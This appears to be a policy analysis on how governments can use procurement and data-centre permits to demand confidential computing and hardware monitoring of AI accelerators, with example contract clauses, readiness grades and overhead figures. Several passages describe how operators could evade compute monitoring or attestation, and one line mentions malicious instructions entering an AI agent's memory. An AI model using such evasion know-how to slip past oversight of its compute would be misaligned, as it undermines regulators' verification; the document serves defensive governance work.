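# Using public procurement and data-centre permits to require confidential computing and hardware monitoring

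## What confidential computing and hardware monitoring do, and how governments can demand them

Confidential computing protects data and code while a computer is processing them. Hardware monitoring measures what AI hardware is, where it is or what its operator uses it for. Both apply to accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies install thousands of accelerators in data centres to train AI models and then to run the trained models to answer requests (inference).

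Governments have security and regulatory reasons to care about confidential computing and hardware monitoring. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, can run the model, so a data centre that holds a leading model is worth breaking into. Some laws also depend on how much computing a developer uses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and it places extra duties on the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that all three rely on computing figures reported by companies and have no independent technical way to check them.

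### One workload inside a trusted execution environment

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network. But a machine normally has to decrypt data into memory before computing on it, and the operator's administrators can read it there. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing the data in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the operator.

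*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a small example in which an encrypted AI model makes predictions from sample health data on a virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud. The model's owner wants to keep the model hidden from Microsoft, and a hospital would want the same for its patients' records. The prototype uses only an Intel processor, but NVIDIA's documents describe much the same steps for accelerators.

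The sequence starts in the factory, where NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each accelerator. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither software, the host machine, nor even the firmware (the built-in code that starts and controls the device) can read this key. The key serves as the device's identity, because anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that particular chip.

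When the machine starts, each layer of software checks the next one before handing over control. The accelerator runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). The machine also measures each piece of software it loads, which means it computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the software at all.

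The trusted execution environment then gathers the measurements of the firmware, operating system and application, adds an identifier for the machine, and signs the result. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone elsewhere check which device, firmware and software are running. A verifier, which may be the customer or an outside service, checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of expected values. NVIDIA's verification service examines evidence from the accelerator and the central processor together, because the protected area spans both.

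Up to this point the model has stayed encrypted. Its owner keeps the decryption key in a separate key service and sets a policy for releasing it. The policy might require the machine to have current firmware and run an approved version of the model. If the attestation satisfies the policy, the service sends the key in a form that only the attested environment can decrypt. The environment then decrypts the model, processes the health data and returns a prediction, which it can encrypt before sending.

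Attestation is enforced by releasing the key only to approved software. An operator can still change the software, but will then not receive the key and will have only an encrypted file.

The protection still depends on the operator and the chip maker not colluding, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that NVIDIA's design does not cover. The check also typically runs only once, at start-up, so it establishes what the machine loaded but leaves no record of the thousands of requests that the model answers afterwards.

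### Monitoring on the chip, beside it and at the building

What an outsider can learn from monitoring, and whom the outsider has to trust, depends mostly on where the instrument sits.

The most detailed view comes from the accelerator itself. NVIDIA's H100, for example, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power, as Ansari notes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could sign such readings with its own key. A regulator could then add up the signed counts from a training run and compare the total with a legal threshold like the one in the AI Act. However, a developer could make the run look smaller by leaving some of the chips out of the report. The counts also don't show what the operations were for. Ansari rates the existing counters the weakest option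 against an operator who wants to cheat, because engineers built them for debugging and made them accessible through the firmware.

A chip can also help prove where it is. In location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers narrows the area further. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer as long as the signing key has stayed inside the chip. Ansari reports an earlier estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Such a network would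 show only roughly where a chip is and would not reveal what it is computing.

Instruments placed beside a chip don't depend on the chip's own reports, but inspectors have to infer what the chip is doing from what the instruments measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines two kinds. One is a network tap, which copies a sample of the data passing between chips or servers so that an analyst can check whether the traffic fits the workload the operator declared. The traffic includes parts of the computation itself, so a tap could reveal a good deal. But the fastest links between accelerators run through proprietary hardware that often shares a package with the chip, so tapping all the traffic would need new equipment, and a tap farther from the chip captures less of it.

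The other sort is a sensor that measures a physical quantity, usually electric current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a probe to the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. That is a strong result for one chip with a laboratory probe, but the classifier cannot identify the model, the data or the customer.

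A regulator is more likely to get a meter installed where power enters the building. Large training runs are visible there because thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and repeat about once a second. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the data centre's power draw jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites these jumps as a possible signal for inspectors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm that needs only two meter readings a second. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Six months earlier, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for this kind of monitoring. The new figure fills that gap, but it comes from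 a mathematical model rather than measurements of a real data centre. Other programs that draw power in a similar rhythm will also set off the detector.

A register that gives each accelerator a unique identifier and tracks it from factory to disposal would show how many chips a site holds and who owns them. The number of chips limits how much the site could compute, and an inspector can check that number by counting them. The register would not show whether the chips were used to train a new model or to forecast the weather.

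### Protecting a customer and informing a state

Confidential computing hides a workload from the machine's operator, which protects a customer's data or a developer's model weights. Hardware monitoring gives an outsider some information about the workload. The two are easy to confuse because the same chip features support both and the same policy papers recommend both, so a government that wants one can easily write a rule that produces the other.

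The commercial product serves the first aim. Its purpose, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), is to keep model weights from cloud operators and users' inputs from model providers. Microsoft sells such a service for AI inference, and *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement involves the customer, the developer and the operator, but no regulator.

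A rule that only required a data centre to use confidential computing would make the weights inside harder to steal, which may be reason enough for the rule. But the regulator would receive nothing, because attestations go to whoever holds the secrets that the machine needs. Even with copies of every attestation, the regulator would learn only that the accelerators were genuine, that their firmware was current, and that each customer's program had a particular hash. A hash identifies a program only to someone who already has that program to compare it with. Without the programs, the regulator could not tell the training of a dangerous model from an insurer's risk calculation.

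Such a rule could even reduce what the regulator can observe. In NVIDIA's full confidential mode, the hardware disables the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing, and limits remote management to anonymous data on the card's health. Baker and colleagues note that network taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the key. Operators also lose visibility, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the lack of monitoring tools that work within confidentiality boundaries as one barrier to wider use of confidential computing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that checking the content of highly confidential cloud workloads for misuse might require further advances in confidential computing.

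Power meters and registers should still work under confidential computing, since encryption hides data but not electricity use. Security engineers treat power analysis as an attack on trusted execution environments because it leaks information, which a regulator can use as a measurement.

Attestation can nonetheless serve both aims. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) names two main properties of a trusted execution environment, isolation and remote attestation. Isolation hides what happens inside the environment, while what attestation reveals depends on who receives it and which program the machine is running. If the regulator knows the program in advance, and the program's output is the fact the regulator wants, a signed result is informative even though everything else stays secret.

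Baker and colleagues set out how this works for a safety test. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the examiner supplies encrypted test questions. Both inspect the testing program's code beforehand, and both give only that program, running on specified hardware, access to what they supplied. The program runs the test without revealing the model's weights to the examiner or the questions to the developer, and a signature confirms that the score came from the approved code. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports a prototype that ran three standard benchmarks inside Amazon's trusted execution environments, at 21.7 times the cost of ordinary inference on a GPU. Most of the increase came from using CPUs instead of GPUs. On the same processor, the overhead was a factor of two.

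O'Gara and colleagues extend the idea to other facts. For example, a customer could prove to a regulator that a training run used or avoided certain data, without revealing the code or the data. All such proofs cover only the runs that the developer chooses to submit. Showing that there were no others would require chips that certify everything they do and prevent their owner from deleting certificates or avoiding making them. Baker and colleagues regard the necessary hardware security as unsolved. Some facts can't be proved this way at all, such as a user's intent, because an accelerator that searches software for vulnerabilities does the same computation whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

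So a government that wants information has to ask for it in addition to confidential computing, and specify which fact it wants to establish, what evidence is required, and who should receive it.

### Asking as a buyer or as a host

Governments can demand confidential computing and hardware monitoring without any power over the chip industry. They can use demand-side instruments, which are rules that work through a government's position as a buyer or host of computing. As a buyer, a ministry can require a feature in its procurement rules and reject suppliers that do not offer it. As a host, a state or city can impose a permit condition, which is a duty attached to an approval that a data centre needs to be built, connected or run.

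Confidential computing is better suited to procurement, and monitoring to permits. A ministry that rents computing is the customer whose data confidential computing protects, so it can hold the key, receive the attestations and refuse to release the key if a check fails. A permitting authority has no such relationship to the workloads in the building, but it has a lasting one with the site, so it can more naturally require a power meter or an equipment register.

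Export controls are the main supply-side instrument, meaning one that works through control over the making or export of chips or chipmaking equipment. Ansari describes them as the most fully implemented hardware-level enforcement measure, and attributes their effect to the small number of firms, chiefly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, that can make advanced chips. Few governments have influence over those firms, but nearly all buy computing and many approve data centres, so more of them can use purchasing rules or permit conditions. The drawback is that these bind only the companies that want a particular contract or site, whereas an export rule can bind every foreign buyer of a chip.

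In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest using public rules to create demand for these features. The paper, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, proposes a tamper-proof enclosure holding an accelerator and a second processor, which would observe everything going in and out and sign claims about it. No such device exists yet. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to grow out of confidential computing, because companies already pay for it to protect their models and its attestation features could have wider uses. They argue that governments could make a secure and verifiable design mandatory for certain uses once it is on the market.

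To speed this up, they recommend policies that would give chip makers a reason to build the features. One is to write the features into export rules. The others would create demand for them. Data-centre security standards could include tamper protection and attestation, for example through FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies. Governments could also require both features in chips they buy for high-security uses, provided that this did not significantly hamper the purchases. The recommended policies do not include permit conditions.

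These are modest proposals, and the NIST draft does not make them law. It presents its prototype as one possible solution, which nobody is obliged to adopt. The two demand-side proposals call for attestation without saying who should receive it, so a government that copied them word for word would improve its own security as a customer but learn nothing about anyone else's computing.

A more immediate obstacle, according to Petrie and colleagues, is that in many cases no applicable standard exists for a rule to cite. Their example is tamper protection for AI chips, and specialists disagree about how much of it to require. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that wipes its keys when someone tries to open it. Ansari argues for tamper evidence, which is design that reveals interference afterwards without necessarily preventing it, on the model of the seals and inspections that nuclear inspectors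 use.

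## Writing a requirement that today's hardware can meet and an inspector can check

Few published standards cover confidential computing or monitoring on AI chips, so a drafter has to put most of the test into the clause itself. A clause that says only "the supplier must use confidential computing" contains no test. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a Google Cloud machine with an NVIDIA H100 accelerator attached to a confidential virtual machine. Secure Boot, the start-up check that refuses unsigned software, was off, and they did not claim that the configuration was fully secure. That is reasonable in a speed test, but a supplier could deliver the same machine to a hospital and arguably meet the clause.

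A supplier could also copy the processor-only prototype in the NIST draft and leave the accelerator, where most of a large model's computation runs, outside the protection.

### Five choices before the wording

Before writing the requirement, the drafter has to decide its purpose, the exact claim the supplier must prove, the mechanism, the evidence, and who checks the evidence.

A health ministry might want to run a model on patient records in a commercial data centre. The purpose of its requirement is to stop the operator's staff from reading the records. The claim to be proved is that every machine that received the ministry's decryption key was, when it received the key, a genuine device of a named type, in confidential mode, with approved firmware and software. The claim has to be this narrow because no machine can prove that the records are safe. The mechanism is attestation combined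 with key release. The evidence is a signed report from the processor and from each accelerator, and the verifier is a body that the ministry trusts and the supplier does not control.

A regulator may want to know whether a site has trained a model above a legal threshold. No current mechanism can prove that no undeclared training run took place, so the written requirement should be weaker. The site must hold the accelerators it has registered, and its electricity use must fit the workloads it has declared. An inspector can check both with a register, a meter and a site visit.

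### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four grades of readiness. The grades are based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a concept to 9 for a proven system. Some mechanisms have two grades because a simple version is ready before a robust one. The last column of the table below adds what each grade means for someone drafting a requirement.

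| Grade | State of the technology | Examples | Use in a clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products (levels 7–9) | Cloud usage records, coarse power monitoring, workload classification with a cooperative operator, physical inspection | Require it |
| Near-term | Engineering work remains, but no basic research (levels 4–6) | Attestation with commercial trusted execution environments, location verification in software, chip registers | Require it after a trial |
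| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype (levels 2–3) | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, attestation that withstands a hostile state | Fund the research |
| Speculative | Concept only (level 1) | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed | Leave it out |

On-chip metering, a tamper-resistant count of operations that the accelerator keeps, is still years away. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years to get it into enough chips. Operators could not comply with a clause that required metering today, because nobody sells it. Ansari warns that such mandates are unenforceable and damage the regulator's credibility, and recommends funding the research instead.

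Even techniques with the top grade need to be treated with caution. Workload classification, which uses power, network and chip-use data to infer whether a job is AI training, has reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative cloud environments. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their workloads, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers.

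A 95% accurate classifier is also less useful when violations are rare. Suppose a site runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of job. It will flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other jobs. Most flags will therefore be false, so a flag can justify questioning the operator but not fining it.

Ansari's "requires R&D" grade for the attestation of AI workloads is already partly out of date. Ansari gave that grade chiefly because confidential mode did not yet work across several accelerators. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, have since hosted two confidential customers side by side on one NVIDIA B300 server, each with its own pair of linked accelerators. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran and trained language models across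 eight NVIDIA B200s.

Both teams tested only within a single server. In confidential mode, the network card can no longer exchange data directly with an accelerator's memory, so traffic between servers takes a slower route, and neither team measured how much this slows it down. A drafter can therefore require confidential mode now for work that fits on eight accelerators, but there is not yet enough evidence to require it for a training run on thousands.

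### A clause for confidential computing

The ministry's clause could read as follows. This is an example and not existing law, and the drafter would set the figures in brackets.

> 1. The supplier shall process protected data and model weights only on machines whose central processor and accelerators all run in confidential mode, with Secure Boot on and debugging off.
> 2. Each machine shall run only firmware and software whose measurements appear on the buyer's approved list. When the buyer removes a version from the list, the supplier shall replace it within [14] days.
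> 3. Each machine shall produce a new attestation before it receives a decryption key and after every restart. The attestation shall cover the processor and every accelerator and include a random number chosen by the verifier. The supplier shall restart each machine at least every [24] hours.
> 4. A verifier not controlled by the supplier, the data-centre operator or the chip maker shall check each attestation. The buyer shall control the service that releases keys.
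> 5. The verifier shall log every key release and the time, device identifiers, measurements and result of every check, in a form that reveals later changes. It shall keep the log for [three] years. The log shall contain no prompts, outputs or customer data.
> 6. If a machine fails or misses a check, the key service shall give it no more keys, and the approved software shall stop the workload and delete its keys within [one] hour. The supplier shall inform the buyer within [24] hours and shall resume only after a successful check.
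> 7. The supplier shall list every cryptographic algorithm that attestation, key release and encryption depend on. It shall replace any of them by software update at the buyer's request, except those that its bid identifies as fixed in hardware.

The requirement bans debugging because confidential mode switches off detailed profiling but does not block the accelerator's debug mode, which Asad and Grunseid used to time individual commands. The random number in paragraph 3 prevents an operator from replaying an old attestation from a machine that has since changed.

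The daily restart is useful because attestation mostly describes start-up. Repeating the attestation an hour later may produce the same measurements even if an attacker has since taken over the running software. Some processors can measure software while it runs, but makers differ, according to Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*. A restart returns any of them to a measured state, and it need not take long. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a confidential B300 with standard software and 8.4 seconds with a tuned loader. Even the slower load takes about a third of 1% of a day, though starting the confidential machine adds some time.

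Paragraph 4 departs from the NIST prototype, in which Intel made the processor, ran the service that verified it and supplied the software that released the key. That arrangement is convenient for a demonstration, but it leaves Intel vouching for its own product. Intel also publishes tools that let an organisation run its own verification, as Ruiloba Portilla notes, so a buyer can already ask for verification that is independent of Intel.

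Paragraph 6 relies on the approved software because nobody can take back a key that a machine already holds. The buyer therefore has to put the stopping rule into the program before approving it. Once the program is on the list, its measurement shows that the rule is still there.

An inspector should check that the key service rejects non-compliant machines as well as accepting compliant ones. The inspector can ask the supplier to start one machine with outdated firmware, another with a single accelerator out of confidential mode, and a third with debugging on. If the key service accepts any of the three, the attestations from the supplier's ordinary machines prove very little.

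This test will not cover one part of the newest multi-accelerator servers. On the B300, software that the operator runs configures the switch linking the accelerators, and Yin and Wang found that a customer cannot yet use attestation to verify that software or its routing settings. Until NVIDIA changes this, a buyer can either restrict the most sensitive work to single accelerators or accept, and state in the contract, that it is trusting the operator to configure the switch properly.

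### What confidential mode costs in speed

Suppliers will object that confidential mode slows their machines. Published losses range from under 1% to about 59%, depending mostly on how often the software passes data or commands between the processor and the accelerator, or between accelerators. These transfers take longer in confidential mode because the machine has to encrypt them. The accelerator itself computes at almost its normal speed. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed on a B300 for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models.

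Asad and Grunseid ran the most controlled comparison. They repeated each test on the same chips and disks in one server with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential mode was on. With a standard release of a popular program for serving models, a single accelerator lost 34% to 39% of its output because the program kept waiting for a transfer that it normally overlaps with other work. The loss was generally around 1% or less with a patched version and a different model.

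A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3% when spread over eight accelerators and 1.5% when spread over four. The loss was larger for shorter answers. It was 14% at 256 tokens (word fragments) per answer and about 1% at 2,048.

Training slowed more than inference. On eight accelerators, training steps took 11% to 13% longer in a common number format and 24% longer in a more compact format, which the paper's headline range leaves out. Software cannot remove this slowdown because it comes from encrypting the traffic between chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low figures, but they also published the unfavourable results.

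Yin and Wang, of the confidential-computing firm Phala, mostly found losses of 13% to 27% on a B300 before tuning. The worst loss was about 59%, when a model handled one request at a time. Their figures come largely from single runs, and in one test, changing a single software setting recovered 57% of the loss. They also found that the same software lost about 10% on a slower NVIDIA card and about 26% on the B300, because the transfers take up a larger share of the time when the computing is faster. A clause meant to outlast one generation of chips should allow for larger losses on faster chips.

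On their rented H100, Wang and colleagues reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two smaller models, calculated as a share of the confidential machine's output. As a share of ordinary output, the losses were 15% and 17.5%. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity to start, and warn that the larger model reached its maximum at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200 the penalty shrinks as inputs grow longer and the machine handles more requests at once.

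The contract should specify how much work the service must deliver with confidential mode on, not any of these percentages, because a small change in workload can shift them by a factor of ten. Before acceptance, the buyer should test this by running its own workload on the same machine with the mode on and off. Paying for completed work rather than hours of accelerator time gives the supplier a reason to install the patches.

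### A clause for monitoring

The regulator's clause uses only mechanisms from the two upper grades. It too is an example.

> 1. The operator shall keep a register of every accelerator on the site, with its maker, model, unique identifier, owner and position, and shall update it within [seven] days of any change.
> 2. The operator shall install sealed meters on the power supply to each computing hall. The meters shall take at least two readings a second and send them, signed, to the inspector.
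> 3. The operator shall declare every workload that uses more than [1,000] accelerators for more than [seven] days, and shall state whether it is training, inference or other work and whether it is part of a larger run elsewhere.
> 4. The inspector may enter on [48] hours' notice, examine the seals, and check a random sample of accelerators against the register. Each accelerator in the sample shall sign a random number with its factory key.
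> 5. If the readings do not fit the declarations, the operator shall explain the difference within [ten] working days, with supporting job records. The inspector shall not treat a classifier's result alone as proof of a breach.
> 6. The inspector shall use the readings only to check declarations under this clause, and shall delete them after [one] year unless a dispute is open.

Kimpson and colleagues' detector works with two readings a second, but its results come from simulation, so a regulator should first try it at a site whose workloads it already knows. The question about larger runs is needed because training no longer has to happen in one place, and a building's meter cannot show that its workload is part of a run that extends to another continent. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and that one project,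 INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

If a fraction *f* of the accelerators does not match the register, a random sample of *n* will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Checking 300 accelerators gives a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of them, almost regardless of how many the site has. For a problem that affects 5%, checking 59 gives the same chance. The inspector has to choose the sample on the day of the inspection, because an operator who knew the selection in advance could prepare those machines.

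The sample covers only the halls the inspector knows about, and the whole clause is weaker against a determined cheat than against a careless operator. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip and off-chip monitoring to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. One of them is estimating how much electricity a given workload should use on a given cluster, which the comparison in paragraph 5 requires.

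### Which standards a clause can cite

A drafter would rather cite a standard than write a page of technical conditions. The NIST draft is the closest match to the confidential-computing clause because it explains attestation and key release step by step. However, it is an initial public draft, and it sets no criteria for compliance. NIST took comments on it until July 13, 2026. A contract can cite the draft for the sequence of steps, but a supplier cannot be certified against it.

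The international standard is further from use. ISO's *Cybersecurity — Confidential computing*, numbered ISO/IEC 25093-1, is still a draft and covers only an overview and concepts. The public enquiry ran until September 3, 2026, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the draft. Once the standard is final, a drafter could borrow its definitions to prevent arguments about what "confidential computing" means, but would still have to write the tests.

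FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, is in force, and accredited laboratories test modules against it. It covers the component that stores keys and performs encryption, and its four levels include requirements for physical protection. At the second level the module must show evidence of any tampering, and at the third it must also erase its keys when someone opens it. A buyer can cite the standard for the service that holds the decryption keys. Certification doesn't establish that an accelerator is in confidential mode or which model is running, so a supplier could hold a valid certificate and still fail every paragraph of the ministry's clause. Broader certification schemes for cloud suppliers don't establish these things either.

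Ruiloba Portilla surveyed 84 standards relevant to hardware verification and found that only 12 apply to GPUs. Of the 84, 17 concern attestation, but none sets a common protocol for different makers' products, and none specifies a tamper-evident log of what a server has done. The counts are rough because this was a supervised student project that used AI tools to find and assess the standards, but a drafter will run into the same gaps. The survey also identifies two usable documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. RFC 9334 defines the roles of attester, verifier and relying party, and RFC 9711 defines a format for attestation data. A clause can cite both to specify the form of the evidence.

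The British government treats much of this as unfinished research. Its *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information published on January 29, listed eight areas that a joint programme of the technology ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre might explore. One is "verifiable confidential compute", where the government seeks stronger assurance and better resistance to side channels (indirect leaks, for example through power use). Another is attestation across hardware, firmware, software and model weights, including practical ways to adopt it in AI clusters.

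The UK government stated that the call was not a procurement, and the call imposes no duty on anyone. The government asked respondents what an operator could retrofit and what a maker would have to build in from the start. The answers will shape technical pilots, and a drafter could use the pilots' results to see which parts of the clause work in a large cluster.

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body whose members include the main chip makers, replied in February. It presented attestation followed by key release as something buyers can use now, and proposed that research focus on a common format for attestation reports from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. Without one, a verifier needs separate software and expertise for each maker, and a clause that names one maker's format excludes the others.

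The Consortium also acknowledged that confidential computing cannot fully prevent someone from extracting a model's abilities by querying it through its normal interface, and does not stop malicious instructions from entering an AI agent's memory. A buyer worried about either risk needs other clauses to address it.

### Trust in the chip maker, privacy and physical attack

Every attestation depends on trusting the chip maker. Bartock and colleagues write that the processor's signing key is genuine because the manufacturer vouches for it. If someone stole the maker's keys, or a government compelled the maker to misuse them, false attestations would look identical to real ones. An independent verifier doesn't solve this, because it relies on the same certificates.

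How much this matters depends on who is relying on the attestation. A ministry that already runs its work on a company's chips has to trust that company anyway, and with attestation it at least doesn't have to trust the data-centre operator too. A state that regards the chipmaker's home country as a rival is in a worse position, but it can give more weight to evidence that doesn't come from the chip, such as meter readings and physical counts. Baker and colleagues list longer-term remedies, including openly published designs for security hardware and methods to compare a scanned chip with its design, but these are still research problems.

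Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring than to confidential computing. Usage records and workload data can reveal a company's plans or its customers' business, and Ansari adds that data-protection law makes it harder to transfer them between the EU and the United States. Ansari also considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible, so a drafter has to decide how much of each to give up.

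The best reply is to collect less data. A meter that takes infrequent readings of a whole hall reveals much less about a workload than a probe that takes frequent readings of a single chip. A log can record the result of a check without the data that passed through the machine, and the Consortium warns that secrets can leak through logs and telemetry. Baker and colleagues would verify only very large uses of computing, involving thousands of chips over several months, which would exempt universities and most businesses. The thresholds in the monitoring clause serve the same purpose.

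Researchers have also defeated some of the hardware's protections by physically attacking the equipment, so no supplier could honestly sign a clause that demanded tamper-proof hardware.

Ansari's case for asking only for tamper evidence depends on who the adversary is. A company trying to avoid fees or reporting duties will mostly look for weaknesses in software and configuration, which signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up check can in principle handle. A well-funded criminal group might attack selected devices physically. A state laboratory could probably defeat any single chip, but doing so for thousands would be implausibly expensive. Hardware is therefore good enough if cheating costs companies and criminal groups more than complying, and if a state that cheats leaves traces for an inspector to find. Tamper evidence works less well against sabotage during design or manufacture,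 which could affect an entire production run before anyone attaches a seal. Ansari considers such sabotage the more serious threat from states.

Tamper evidence works better for monitoring than for confidentiality. If an inspector finds a broken seal on a meter, the regulator can still demand records, search the site and impose a penalty. But by the time a ministry finds that someone opened a server last month, patient records or model weights may already have been stolen, and a penalty won't recover them. The ministry's clause should therefore treat tamper evidence as a minimum and also require locked and guarded rooms now. Once such products exist, it could require accelerator enclosures that erase their keys when opened.

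### Cryptography that the supplier can replace

Both clauses depend on digital signatures, and the confidential-computing clause also depends on encryption. An algorithm that is safe when the buyer signs the contract may become unsafe before the contract ends if researchers find a mathematical weakness in it or someone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break it. NIST has chosen post-quantum standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

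A drafter cannot know in advance which algorithm will fail, but a clause can require that any of them be replaceable and prefer the post-quantum standards wherever a product supports them. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it years later, so the encryption used now has to stay secure for as long as the data is sensitive. The Consortium recommends post-quantum encryption for this reason. Once someone can exploit a broken signature scheme, an operator could forge attestations, and the verifier would approve them and the key service would release the keys.

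Today's hardware can meet only part of this requirement. A supplier can update the software that encrypts traffic, releases keys and signs logs, but Ansari points out that replacing an algorithm built into the chip may mean replacing the chip. The factory-fused key that signs an accelerator's attestations is the hardest part to change. Paragraph 7 of the ministry's clause therefore requires the supplier to identify any algorithms built into the chip in its bid. The buyer can then compare suppliers on this point and avoid signing a contract that would outlast a signature scheme it cannot change.

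## Putting the requirement into public purchases

The ministry's clause is not binding until the ministry includes it in a purchase. The clause could go in several parts of the purchase, and the choice determines who checks the supplier's claim, when they check it, and what the ministry can do if the claim is false.

### Six places in a purchase

| Place | What it controls | What to put there | If the supplier fails |
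|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for bidding | Which companies may compete | Facts about the company, such as having staff who can run attested machines | The buyer excludes the company |
| Technical specification | What the product must do | Confidential mode on every processor and accelerator, attestation before key release | The buyer rejects the bid or refuses delivery |
| Points in scoring | Which acceptable bid wins | Features that come in degrees, such as speed in confidential mode | The bid loses points |
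| Contract duty | What the supplier does after the award | Firmware updates, logs, notice of failed checks | The buyer withholds payment, claims damages or ends the contract |
| Certification scheme | What an outside assessor has approved | Tests that many buyers need in the same form | The supplier loses the certificate and the contracts that depend on it |
| Advance commitment | What the buyer will purchase once it exists | Accelerator enclosures that erase their keys when opened | The buyer does not pay |

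A confidential-computing requirement usually needs both a specification that machines must meet on delivery and a contract duty to keep them compliant afterwards. With only the specification, a ministry could accept a compliant server in January and have no claim when the operator switched debugging on in March.

Conditions for bidding are poorly suited to requiring a hardware feature, because a company with years of experience in confidential computing can still offer servers that don't support it.

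If a buyer awards points for hardware security instead of requiring it, an unprotected bid can win. Suppose price carries 50 points out of 100 and hardware security carries 10. The cheapest bid gets all 50 price points, and more expensive bids get fewer, in inverse proportion to their price. If two bids are otherwise equal, an unprotected one ties with a fully protected one that costs 25% more. A buyer should therefore never use points for something it cannot do without. Points suit features that only some suppliers can offer so far, such as attestation of the switch that links the accelerators.

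A certificate saves each buyer from repeating the same test, but it needs a stable standard, and the standards for accelerators are not ready. If nobody sells the product yet, a buyer can make an advance commitment to purchase a set quantity at a set price if someone meets a specification by a given date. The supplier bears the risk that the design fails, while the buyer may have to pay for something it no longer wants.

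### What a breach costs the supplier

Ordinary contract remedies work best when the contract specifies them in advance. The Pentagon's contract templates do this for a different AI duty, political neutrality in language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, and the department treats the duty as a material term, so it has grounds to act if the contractor fails to correct the problem. A drafter could borrow the written notice and the material term. Fifteen business days is far too long for a machine that has failed attestation, so the ministry's clause stops the workload automatically and leaves any dispute to be resolved afterwards.

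American buyers have a stronger remedy in the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment must pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In November 2026 the defence suppliers ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million under the act without admitting liability, as Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports. The government alleged that they had stored defence documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required standard, and had gone without security plans for long periods. Consultants had told the companies in 2018 and again in 2024 that dozens of controls were missing, which would have given them scores of −59 and 21 on a scale where 110 means full compliance.

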